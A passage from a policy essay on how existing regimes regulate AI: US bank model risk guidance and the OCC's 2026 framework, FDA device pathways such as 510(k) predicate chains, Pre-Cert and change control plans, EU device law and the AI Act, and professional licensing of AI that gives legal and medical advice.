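| Definition of a model | Quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates | The same, but the method must be "complex"; simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without statistical, economic or financial theory are excluded |
| Model risk | Potential for adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Potential for adverse financial consequences |
| Banks covered | Banks of all sizes, with simpler steps for smaller ones | Mainly banks with assets above $30 billion |
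| Periodic review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model and its use |
| Validators | Generally people who did not build or use the model | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

Banks that ignore the new guidance won't face supervisory criticism for that alone. This is a smaller change than it appears, because the agencies had already adopted rules in 2021 limiting the force of guidance. The agencies can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so badly that it becomes unsafe. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

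The agencies said they excluded generative and agentic AI because the models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They told banks to use their own risk management and governance to choose controls for anything outside the guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that this leaves bankers on their own to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI.

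Path dependence may help explain why the guidance excludes language models. The old steps fit them badly, so officials may have preferred to leave an open gap rather than pretend that the steps work. But officials loosened the guidance for conventional models at the same time, and the poor fit with language models can't explain why small banks or annual reviews needed different treatment. A preference for lighter supervision explains more of the revision. *Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, argued in July that banks should decide their own best uses of new technology.

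The OCC announced in April that the agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information on model risk management generally and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have published it.

Examiners could not wait for it. By June they were asking about AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) described the questions, document lists and risk tiers that the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, published in September for examiners who choose to use them. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach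 to agentic AI. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks.

### The OCC fills part of the gap

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out.

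OCC (2026) gave examiners a framework with sixteen components, one of which extends model risk management. Examiners may use it to supplement existing practices, but they should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. So the OCC brought back parts of the old method less than seven months after excluding these systems from the guidance. Its examiners needed something to use, and they already knew that method. This is better evidence of path dependence than the April exclusion. Harker (2026) would probably call it good fit instead, since he thinks, in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, that some of the examiners' existing tools can help keep AI systems safe.

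The OCC now lets examiners rank risks by what a system can do, how much damage a mistake could cause and how closely people supervise it, instead of by how sophisticated the technology is. In the agency's example, a simple rules-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The April definition of a model excludes many simple programs of that kind. For the bank's letter-drafting tool, examiners can now focus on whether an employee approves each letter or the tool sends it and waives the fee itself, which is a much more useful distinction than whether the output is a number.

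Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no enforceable requirements and no new expectations for banks. A bank "may" document what a system is for, who can use it and which actions it could take. It may monitor rare but serious failures as well as average performance, which partly addresses the problem of treating all wrong letters alike. Its internal reports may cover concentrations, which comes closest to addressing the problem of a shared supplier, but each bank would report on its own position.

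### One model behind many banks

Bank-by-bank validation can miss a problem that appears only when many banks use the same model. Suppose a credit model turns away one good applicant in 20. If five banks use entirely unrelated models with that error rate, the chance that all five turn away the same good applicant is 1 in 3.2 million. If they use the same model with the same data and cut-off, the chance is 1 in 20. Each bank's validators would find a 5 per cent error rate in both cases. Real lenders fall in between, because they buy much of their data from the same few credit bureaus.

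Both versions of the American guidance tell banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. But a bank can do this only for the models it knows about, which are mostly its own.

Regulators could address the problem by examining the supplier directly. A single team with access to the supplier's test records could learn more than twenty banks that each test the model from outside. Regulators could also limit how many banks rely on one model for the same task. Bank supervisors already set a similar limit on how much a bank may lend to one borrower. A limit on a shared model would be harder to apply, because someone would have to count its users across the market and then tell some banks to switch to a model that might be worse. Dependence on a shared model isn't new, since many American lenders have relied on scores from one company, FICO, for decades.

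The concern was public well before the 2021 request for information. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017), the Financial Stability Board, an international body whose members include the Federal Reserve, warned that dependence on outside AI suppliers could create systemically important companies beyond regulators' reach. The American agencies therefore had reason to ask about it, and they already had some power to act because the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets them examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks. The OCC has more recently asked small banks about their experience with core service providers and other vendors, according to *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination*. Examining banks individually may have made supplier oversight less prominent, but it was still available to the agencies.

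Britain and the EU have gone further with regimes for critical third parties, meaning suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms. Under a 2023 statute, the British Treasury can designate such a supplier, and the financial regulators can then set rules for its services, demand information and investigate. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers.

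The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since January 2025. European supervisors named the first 19 critical suppliers that November. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The supervisors can inspect these suppliers and make recommendations. If a supplier ignores a serious recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service.

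Both regimes grew out of concern about outsourcing and technology failures, so they deal mainly with whether a service is secure and keeps running. Neither is well suited to a language model that stays online but gives customers of ten banks the same wrong answer about late fees. The EU separately regulates developers of general-purpose models, but doesn't require them to check such answers.

Neither regime limits how many banks may rely on one model. DORA requires each firm to consider its dependence on a supplier before signing a contract for an important function, so the judgement is again made firm by firm. But firms must also keep registers of their technology contracts, and European supervisors used those registers to identify the 19 critical suppliers. Similar records of which AI model each bank uses, and for what, would give regulators the count they need for a limit.

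## Medical device law and the intended use of AI

A bank examiner can ask about any model that a bank relies on, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must first establish that a product is a medical device. That depends largely on what the maker intends the product to do. Software that outlines shapes in images is a device if its maker sells it for outlining tumours, but not if the maker sells it for outlining potatoes on a conveyor belt.

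Congress wrote the main device law in 1976 with physical objects in mind. According to Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, FDA officials knew by the mid-1980s that software was different but chose to regulate it as a device. Vincent Brannigan, a professor at the University of Maryland, told a congressional committee in 1986 that the officials thought of software as "some kind of new bedpan". The FDA published its draft software policy the following year. It now uses "software as a medical device" for programs that have a medical purpose and aren't part of a physical device, including machine-learning tools. Kim considers including machine learning a worse mistake than treating software as a device, because a reviewer can read ordinary code to see what it does but can't read a neural network's learned weights in the same way.

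### How a device reaches the American market

Take a company that wants to sell software for finding broken bones on X-rays. It goes through roughly these steps:

1. It states the intended use, including the patients and conditions the software is for.
2. It looks for an existing category of device with that use. Each category has a risk class. Class I devices, such as bandages, need only follow general rules on matters such as manufacturing. Class II devices may also have "special controls", such as particular tests. Class III devices normally need full approval, based on clinical evidence.
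3. For most Class II devices, it notifies the FDA under section 510(k) of the statute and names a predicate, meaning a similar device already legally on the market.
4. The FDA decides whether the two are "substantially equivalent". They must have the same intended use. The new device may use different technology if the evidence shows that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and it raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness.
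5. If there is no suitable predicate and the risk is low or moderate, the company can make a "De Novo" request. The FDA then creates a new category, and later companies can name the device as their predicate.

IntuitionLabs (2026) reports that the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, though the FDA warns that the list is incomplete. When the list had 1,247 entries, 96 per cent of them had come through the 510(k) pathway, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. Kim counted only 16 in Class III.

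The category depends mainly on the intended use, so the technology has little effect on the risk class. Kim notes that software for analysing snoring and software for assessing strokes are both in Class II. The five largest categories, which contain nearly half of all AI devices, have no special controls for AI.

Kim also describes 510(k) as a route with no testing requirements, which overstates the problem. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* says AI submissions can include both laboratory and clinical studies. The statute lets the FDA ask for the data it needs to make the comparison, but requires it to consider the least burdensome way of doing so. A study published in August 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, gives its main finding in its title. Its co-author Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez said the team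 had expected thin evidence but "did not expect three", in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. The other 1,354 may still work, since a device can find fractures accurately even if no one has shown that patients recover better.

### From broken bones to prostate cancer

The statutory predicate rule makes device regulation path dependent, because what a company must prove about a new device depends on what other companies have already sold. The company's choice of predicate determines the new device's class, its special controls and the information the FDA needs about it.

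*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced the chains of predicates behind 98 AI devices that detect, diagnose or prioritise findings on medical images. One chain starts with OsteoDetect, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to find broken bones. The makers of Transpara, which looks for breast cancer, named OsteoDetect as its predicate. Makers of later breast cancer detectors named Transpara, and the chain went on to include a device for prostate cancer. In another chain, a device for breast lesions led to a second breast device, which became the predicate for software that looks for coronary artery disease.

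Chains of software predicates moved from one use to another in this way before the current wave of AI. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a 1995 test for illicit drugs that was the predicate for software used to diagnose autoimmune disorders. That software was then the predicate for a 2008 test that identifies where a tumour originated. All three compare a sample with a database.

Most of the 98 devices did not change task in this way. Youssef and colleagues found no mismatch with the original device's function among the 67 that prioritise urgent scans or the six that only detect findings. A change of task also does not show that a device works badly, since the FDA can ask the maker of a breast cancer detector for results on breast images. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) reported frequent changes of task in radiology and described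 them as a safety concern, but found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

Many AI devices also descend from devices without AI. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined 168 devices authorised in 2024. Their makers had named 141 different predicates, 50 of which were not on the FDA's list of AI devices.

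The urn model of path dependence fits the 510(k) route better than it fits any single predicate. Each clearance adds a device that later applicants can cite, which makes the route easier to use. The route is also faster than De Novo, with a median review of 151 days in 2024 against 372, although some of that difference must come from the novelty of De Novo devices. But no single predicate has come to dominate. Only 14 of the 141 predicates served more than one device that year, and the median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years.

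The FDA's classification of one device still affects how later devices can reach the market. If the FDA had put OsteoDetect in Class III, Transpara's makers could not have used it as a predicate for a 510(k) clearance. Kim would keep the predicate system only if an AI device had to perform at least as well as its predicate on recently collected data that its developers did not use for training.

### The Pre-Cert pilot

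In July 2017 the FDA set out to learn whether it could assess a software developer thoroughly and then review less of each product. The history below comes largely from the FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022).

Under the design, the FDA would first conduct an "excellence appraisal" of the company, looking at how it handled patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility and cybersecurity, and whether it dealt with problems before they caused harm. It would then decide whether a particular product from that company needed review before sale, and any such review would be shorter than usual. After launch, the company would share data on how the product performed.

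Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit and Samsung. The FDA stopped at nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or organisations the same questions.

The FDA published its working model and test plan in 2019. Its staff reviewed old applications to see whether a company appraisal could replace some of the software documents. Reviewers could work with a bare statement that a company had passed or a full report, but summaries with an intermediate level of detail raised more questions than they answered. The FDA also tried the method on new De Novo applications. It prepared a mock file for each alongside the ordinary one, and the ordinary review still decided whether the product could be sold.

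Using only De Novo applications left the FDA with few devices to test. It also prevented the FDA from confining the experiment to the pilot's participants. Each De Novo decision creates a category with its own special controls, and under the predicate rule those controls bind every later company that claims equivalence. Any controls written for the pilot would therefore have applied to companies that had never joined it.

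The FDA also had no power to make participants provide information beyond what the statute already required, although they volunteered a good deal. It collected 250 indicators and metrics on matters such as complaints, defects and withdrawn updates, but struggled to make them comparable between companies.

In September 2022 the FDA ended the Pre-Cert pilot and concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities". It asked for new legislation to supplement the existing routes. Al-Faruque (2022) reported in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* that several senators had already objected that the programme exceeded the agency's powers, and that one expert who had warned about this early on felt vindicated.

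This is one of the clearer cases of an existing regime ruling out an option, because officials tried it and then recorded which parts of the existing statute obstructed it. But the pilot also raised an objection on the merits, because the FDA found that appraising a company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. A member of Congress who read the report could reasonably have wanted better evidence before changing the law.

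### The change control plan

In April 2019 the FDA published *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications*, a discussion paper on the narrower problem of updates to AI devices. Nearly all the AI devices it had authorised were "locked", meaning the same input always gives the same output, whereas an adaptive device keeps learning after sale. Under the existing rules, a maker who retrained a device and significantly changed its performance would need to apply again, perhaps several times a year.

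The FDA proposed that a device maker could use its first application to describe the changes it expected and how it would control them. The proposal distinguished changes in the software's performance, such as finding more breast lesions, from changes in the data it accepts and changes in its intended use, such as moving from "an aid in diagnosis" to a definitive diagnosis. The proposal drew on the Pre-Cert model, and the law firm Akin Gump quickly suggested in *FDA's AI White Paper* (2019) that it might become an alternative to that model.

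The FDA asked in its consultation whether its types of software change matched what developers do in practice, and what it should add. From the start, it had excluded software that isn't a device. It had little choice, because it can regulate only devices. The consultation was therefore about how device law should handle updates, not which AI health products fall outside device law.

Smith, Abhari and colleagues (2020), in *Industry ties and evidence in public comments on the FDA framework*, analysed the 125 comments. Industry sent 51 per cent of them, and at least 63 per cent came from people or groups with financial ties to industry. The researchers could confirm the absence of such ties for only ten comments. They found that 86 per cent of comments cited no scientific literature. They did not classify the opinions expressed, so their figures can't show whether commenters with financial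 ties were more likely to support the plan. MedTech Dive found industry broadly pleased, and two trade groups wanted the plan extended to Class III devices. The FDA proposed the idea before it received the comments, so they can't be its source, although companies may well have lobbied earlier.

*FDA's software pre-cert program to advance only incrementally* (McCarty, 2022) reported that the device fee bill pending in May 2022 offered no new powers for a novel software framework. That December, three months after the Pre-Cert report, Congress instead authorised predetermined change control plans in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act.

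| | Pre-Cert | Change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the FDA assesses | The company's way of working | One product and its planned changes |
| What the company avoids | Some or all of the review of later products | A new application for each planned update |
| Main evidence | Appraisal of the company and its performance data | A description of the changes and the tests each new version must pass |
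| Relation to the 1976 law | Needed a new route | Added to the existing routes |
| Result | Ended in September 2022 | Authorised by Congress in December 2022 |

The statute sensibly protects against drift by allowing a later company to use as its predicate only the version that the FDA originally authorised, not one that the maker has since changed under a plan.

Kim doubts that plans suit machine learning. In one experiment, researchers retrained a language model several times, changing only the random starting values of its final layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. A plan can require every retrained version to pass the same test, but the test data then matter a great deal. A 2022 review that Kim cites found that 70 of 86 AI systems for radiology did worse on data that wasn't used to develop them. Makers have also been slow to use the plans, which Almarie and colleagues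 found in 28 of the 168 device summaries from 2024.

### A chatbot with no declared medical use

The tenant who asked a general chatbot about three days of chest tightness, and was told it was probably stress, got an answer that no device reviewer had checked. The provider's disclaimer alone does not settle the product's intended use under American law, because FDA regulations refer to "objective intent", which officials can infer from advertising, product design and distribution. A provider that advertised its assistant for chest pain would have trouble relying on a disclaimer. But the FDA has much less evidence of medical intent when a provider sells a general assistant that answers medical questions among thousands of other kinds.

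In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot to which people can connect their medical records, and described it as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. If a small company built an app on the same model, tested it on chest symptoms and advertised the results, the app would almost certainly be a medical device. The company would have done the testing that a regulator would want, but advertising the results would give it more legal duties. This poor incentive follows directly from using intended use as the trigger for regulation.

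On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised two guidance documents on which products device law covers. The first concerns clinical decision support. A 2016 statute exempts certain software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided they can review the basis for a recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA previously treated software that gave a single recommendation as outside the exemption. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the exemption's other conditions are met. The second document, on low-risk wellness products, lets makers of wearables report measurements such as blood pressure for wellness purposes in more cases than before.

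Neither document clearly covers the tenant's question. The decision support exemption requires the user to be a health professional, and a patient asking about chest tightness wants more than encouragement to live healthily. The chatbot stays outside device regulation because its provider declares no medical purpose and the FDA has not decided to look beyond that declaration.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice isn't binding, devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to generative AI. In its briefing for the meeting, the FDA acknowledged that generative AI can make it hard to define the limits of a device's intended use. At a second meeting, in November 2025, the committee discussed mental health. The FDA presented an imaginary prescription chatbot that treats adults with depression, then asked how the risks would change if people could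 get it without a prescription or if it treated children. Members were concerned about suicidal users and wanted human clinicians to have a role. The exercise was useful, but the imaginary chatbot was openly presented as a treatment for depression, and many people already discuss their depression with general chatbots whose makers make no such claim.

The FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). This is hard to confirm from the FDA's own *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, where the agency says it is still developing ways to identify devices that use language models. If this is right, the kind of AI most widely used for health questions has so far reached the public outside the approval system.

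### Two European laws for one device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires each maker to evaluate its own device clinically, although it may sometimes use data from an equivalent device. European law has no counterpart to the US 510(k) chain. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a class that requires assessment by a notified body. But the regulation also depends on the maker's stated purpose, so a general chatbot with no stated medical purpose falls outside the regulation, much as it does under US law.

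The AI Act builds on that classification by counting an AI device as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. This makes most diagnostic AI high-risk under both laws. The maker must then follow both laws' rules on risk management and documentation, plus the AI Act's requirements on training data and human oversight. It can put the documentation for both laws in one technical file and have one notified body assess it. In June 2025 the EU groups that coordinate national authorities on devices and on AI published joint guidance on how to do this.

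The AI Act also has a provision much like the FDA's change control plan. If a provider specifies a change in advance and the initial assessment covers it, the change doesn't require a new assessment. The FDA published its version two years before the Commission proposed the Act.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider reform of device law. It would put some software into lower risk classes, and move medical devices to the part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission could instead write AI requirements into device law. Device makers had complained about paying for overlapping checks, and the proposal would give them most of what they wanted. But patient protection would depend on requirements that nobody has yet written. A device that no longer needs a notified body because of its lower risk class would also stop being high-risk under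 this part of the AI Act.

Parliament and the Council must both agree to that proposal before it becomes law. The AI Omnibus has already made the equivalent change for machinery, but it kept medical devices in the same group as toys and lifts, for which the high-risk duties are postponed and open to exemptions.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

The idea of applying the FDA model to AI in general goes back at least to Andrew Tutt's 2017 proposal for a licensing agency. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that September calling for licensing by an independent body, but Congress has not created one.

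Requiring approval before sale is attractive because a company has to produce evidence while it still has a strong reason to do so, and a regulator with its own scientists can check that evidence. Smakman and Davies draw this lesson from British medicines regulation. They want regulators and independent bodies to develop the tests, because companies that write their own can choose ones they will pass. They also warn that giving a regulator a second duty to promote innovation can weaken safety without much public benefit. Kim adds that medicines are like neural networks because scientists often can't explain how a drug works, so they test it on people to find out whether it does.

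The effect of modelling an AI agency on the FDA depends heavily on which part of the FDA it copies. Advocates usually have drug approval in mind, but nearly all AI medical devices have reached the market through the 510(k) route. An AI agency under pressure to work quickly could easily develop a similar route, in which a developer compares each new model with its previous one. Both would have the same intended use, "general assistance", even if the new model could do far more. The agency would therefore need a rule that treats a large gain in capability as a reason for a full review.

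A medicine trial tests one drug for a particular condition in a defined group of patients. No trial could cover everything people might ask a general model. The agency could instead test for a few specific dangers, such as help with making weapons, or approve particular uses, such as assessing chest pain. Testing for specific dangers is feasible but would not address most bad advice. Approving particular uses is roughly what device law already does, and it would leave the same gap for products whose makers declare no intended use.

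Kim does not think the FDA's drug centre should take over medical AI either. Its staff would need expertise that they could use for little else, and they would have to deal with constant software updates. For the long term, Kim prefers a new centre within the FDA, partly because AI is starting to blur the line between a product and a practitioner.

Requiring approval before sale would favor large developers, which can pay for a long review more easily than new competitors can. This is a reason for some suspicion when the head of a leading company asks for licensing. Delay can also hurt people, and the FDA now counts a patient's lack of access to a potentially life-saving treatment as a safety concern. This kind of approval also would not cover a powerful model that a developer uses only inside its own company, because the model is never sold.

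A stricter approval system for AI could leave injured people with fewer rights to sue than a weaker one, unless Congress said otherwise. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let state-law claims over a 510(k) device proceed, largely because that route examines equivalence and not safety. In *Riegel* (2008), the Court held that federal law displaced a patient's state-law claims over a device that had gone through full approval.

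## Professional licensing and AI that gives advice

People who ask a chatbot about a lease or chest tightness want the kind of help a lawyer or doctor provides, and the law reserves much of that work for people with a licence. In California, for example, it is a crime to diagnose or treat an illness without the proper certificate.

Software can't hold a professional licence, which leaves two ways to classify an AI system that gives advice. It may be a professional's tool, in which case the professional is responsible for its output, or an unlicensed practitioner, which means the company behind it is breaking the law.

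### A lawyer's instrument

Most states adapt the model rules of the American Bar Association (ABA) for their own lawyers. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, treats generative AI as a tool and applies lawyers' existing duties to its use. Lawyers must have "a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of any tool they use, get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from it, and check the tool's output.

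How much lawyers need to check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who wants summaries of a large set of contracts can test the tool on a few first and, if those summaries are accurate, may not need to review the rest manually. Fees are based on the time the lawyer spends. If entering the facts for a court document takes 15 minutes, the lawyer may bill for those minutes and for reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved.

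The opinion gives lawyers sensible advice, but it does not help a tenant who asks a chatbot about a lease, because it binds only lawyers and the tenant does not have one.

### An unlicensed practitioner

Courts have occasionally treated software as an unlicensed practitioner. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that Parsons Technology was practising law without a licence by selling *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that asked customers questions and filled in legal forms. Within months the Texas legislature exempted software that carries a clear disclaimer that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court set the ruling aside. The exemption did not require anyone to check the quality of the forms.

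Improvements in software can also change which work is reserved for lawyers. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York considered a lawyer's claim for overtime pay for sorting documents by preset criteria. It reasoned that someone who does only what a machine could do alone is not practising law. If other courts followed this reasoning, better AI would keep shrinking the work that only lawyers may do.

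Illinois treated AI as an unlicensed practitioner in a 2025 statute. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bars any company from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed individual conducts it. The act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health". Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it detect emotions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or produce treatment plans without their "review and approval". Therapeutic communication includes "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy", so a therapist could not give clients a chatbot to use between sessions even if trials had shown that it helped. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

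The Act exempts public self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". A general chatbot may well fall outside the Act for that reason, even if people confide in it every night, much as a general assistant falls outside medical device law when its developer declares no medical purpose. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so its limits on therapists' use of AI don't cover psychiatrists. Nevada passed a similar law in the same year.

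The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) is narrower. It prohibits an AI system's advertising or functions from using words or letters that imply that the system's advice comes from "a natural person in possession of the appropriate license". Health licensing boards can seek injunctions, and each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), earlier law explicitly covered only individuals or corporations posing as medical providers.

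According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), the bill's sponsors, a doctors' association and a trade union, argued for it by citing misinformation, bias, misdiagnosis, loss of privacy and other dangers of AI in healthcare. The law addresses none of these directly. The sponsors were concerned about the quality of advice, but they extended an existing law that protects professional titles, so a chatbot that introduces itself as software can recommend a dangerous dose and still comply.

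DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer agency, accused the company of never testing whether its output matched the quality of a human lawyer's work. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The FTC relied on the law of deceptive advertising, so a company that made weaker claims would have needed less evidence.

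### Why somebody has to sign

Whether the software is classified as an instrument or as an unlicensed practitioner, the result is demand for a human reviewer. If it is an instrument, a professional has to answer for what it produces. If it is an unlicensed practitioner, the obvious way to make the service lawful is to have a professional approve its output. A board can then discipline the professional who signed. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, argued for human review in Fortune (2026), saying that medicine involves "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as the right answer.

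Experiments suggest that reviewers often miss a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

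Jabbour and colleagues found a smaller effect in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), which gave 457 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians got 73 per cent of the diagnoses right. A fairly accurate model raised that by about 3 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11. Showing clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model didn't significantly help. The figures from both experiments can't be applied directly to a clinic, because the researchers planted more errors than a good system would make and no real patient was at risk, but they do show that expertise alone is a weak safeguard.

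In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The duty to sign court papers did not stop the false citations from reaching the court, but it let the judge hold the lawyers responsible for them.

*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, explains why this result is predictable. It argues that combining a person with a machine creates a new system with failures of its own. For example, a reviewer may lose practice, get bored, or receive a difficult case too late to do anything useful. Legislators often assume instead that people and machines have complementary strengths and that a combination will have both.

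They add that legislators may want a human reviewer to correct errors, give reasons, treat the affected person with dignity, take the blame, slow the process down, or preserve a job. A reviewer who is there to correct errors needs time, information and the authority to overrule the machine, while one who is there to take the blame only has to be named. They therefore want legislators to specify the reviewer's role and regulate the whole arrangement, including the reviewer's training and working conditions, as regulators do for nuclear plants and railways. Illinois's "review and approval" clause sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't specify what the therapist must look at. The ABA's contract example is better in this respect, because the lawyer tests the tool before relying on it.

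### Licensing something other than a person

One alternative is to license the system itself. In *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2024), David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel proposed regulating generative AI in medicine more like a clinician than a device. Eric Bressman and colleagues made a similar case in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). A system would pass competence tests, work under supervision for a period and then receive a licence for a defined range of tasks. A regulator could later restrict or suspend the licence.

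Licensing the AI system itself is attractive because someone would examine the advice and not merely the person who signs it. But a board would learn less from examining software than from examining a doctor. A doctor who passes has also spent years with patients, so the board can reasonably assume many abilities that it never tested. A language model may pass the same examination and then make a mistake that no doctor would. The board would also have to decide whether a licence still applies after the model is updated. Suspension would be a blunt penalty, since it would take the system away from every patient at once.

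The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill introduced in Congress by Representative David Schweikert, would come close to this. It would amend federal drug law so that a "practitioner" who may prescribe includes an AI system that the state has authorised to prescribe and the FDA has authorised as a device. Schweikert also introduced a version in 2023, and Congress has enacted neither. The bill doesn't describe how a state should decide whether to authorise a system, so the states would have to do most of the design.

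A second alternative is to license the firm. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority already authorises law firms, including some owned by non-lawyers. In May 2025 it authorised Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. The regulator checked how the firm would supervise quality and protect client confidentiality. The system is not allowed to suggest case law, because the risk that it would invent cases is too high. Named solicitors remain accountable for its output.

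Most American states can't easily copy this, because their professional rules ban people who aren't lawyers from owning law firms or sharing legal fees. Arizona abolished its ban in 2021, but the American Bar Association reaffirmed its support for such bans the following year. The rule long predates language models and is officially meant to protect lawyers' independence, but it also keeps most AI companies from becoming regulated law firms, even if they would welcome the regulation. This is a strong case of an older regime removing an option, since England shows that the option can work.

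The third alternative is to give the developer a professional's duty of loyalty. A lawyer can't advise a tenant while secretly taking money from the landlord, but licensing law places no such duty on the company that runs a chatbot. Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that online companies which collect sensitive information from people who depend on them should owe duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. A loyal adviser can still be incompetent, so some test of quality would also be needed.

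Utah has enacted a small part of the idea. Its 2025 law on mental health chatbots limits when companies can sell users' health information or use their messages to target advertising. A company also has a defence against certain claims of unlicensed practice if it has adopted a detailed safety policy that provides for regular testing and the involvement of licensed therapists in development. Illinois and Utah responded differently to the same kind of product in the same year, so licensing law left legislators some choice.

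### Utah's trial in law

In August 2020 the Utah Supreme Court, which regulates the state's lawyers, began a pilot program that let approved firms have nonlawyer owners or provide legal help through nonlawyers or software. A new office sorted applicants by risk and placed software that operated without a lawyer in the highest-risk group.

The office defined three harms to look for: a consumer might get a wrong or inappropriate legal result, fail to exercise a legal right because of bad advice, or buy a service they did not need. Participants had to report data and complaints, and lawyers audited samples of the riskier work. The tenant with the wrong advice about a lease and an old debt would suffer the first two harms, which no licensing board would normally look for unless somebody complained about a particular lawyer.

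The office received few complaints of harm relative to the number of services participants provided. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because people who get bad legal advice often don't realise it. Few participants offered software without a lawyer involved, so the trial provided more evidence about the rules on who may own a law firm than about AI. The court later tightened the conditions for entry, and the number of participants fell sharply.

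### Utah's trial in prescription renewal

In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive state rules for companies testing AI. In January 2026, the office let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The agreement lasts 12 months and includes the state's licensing division as a party (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

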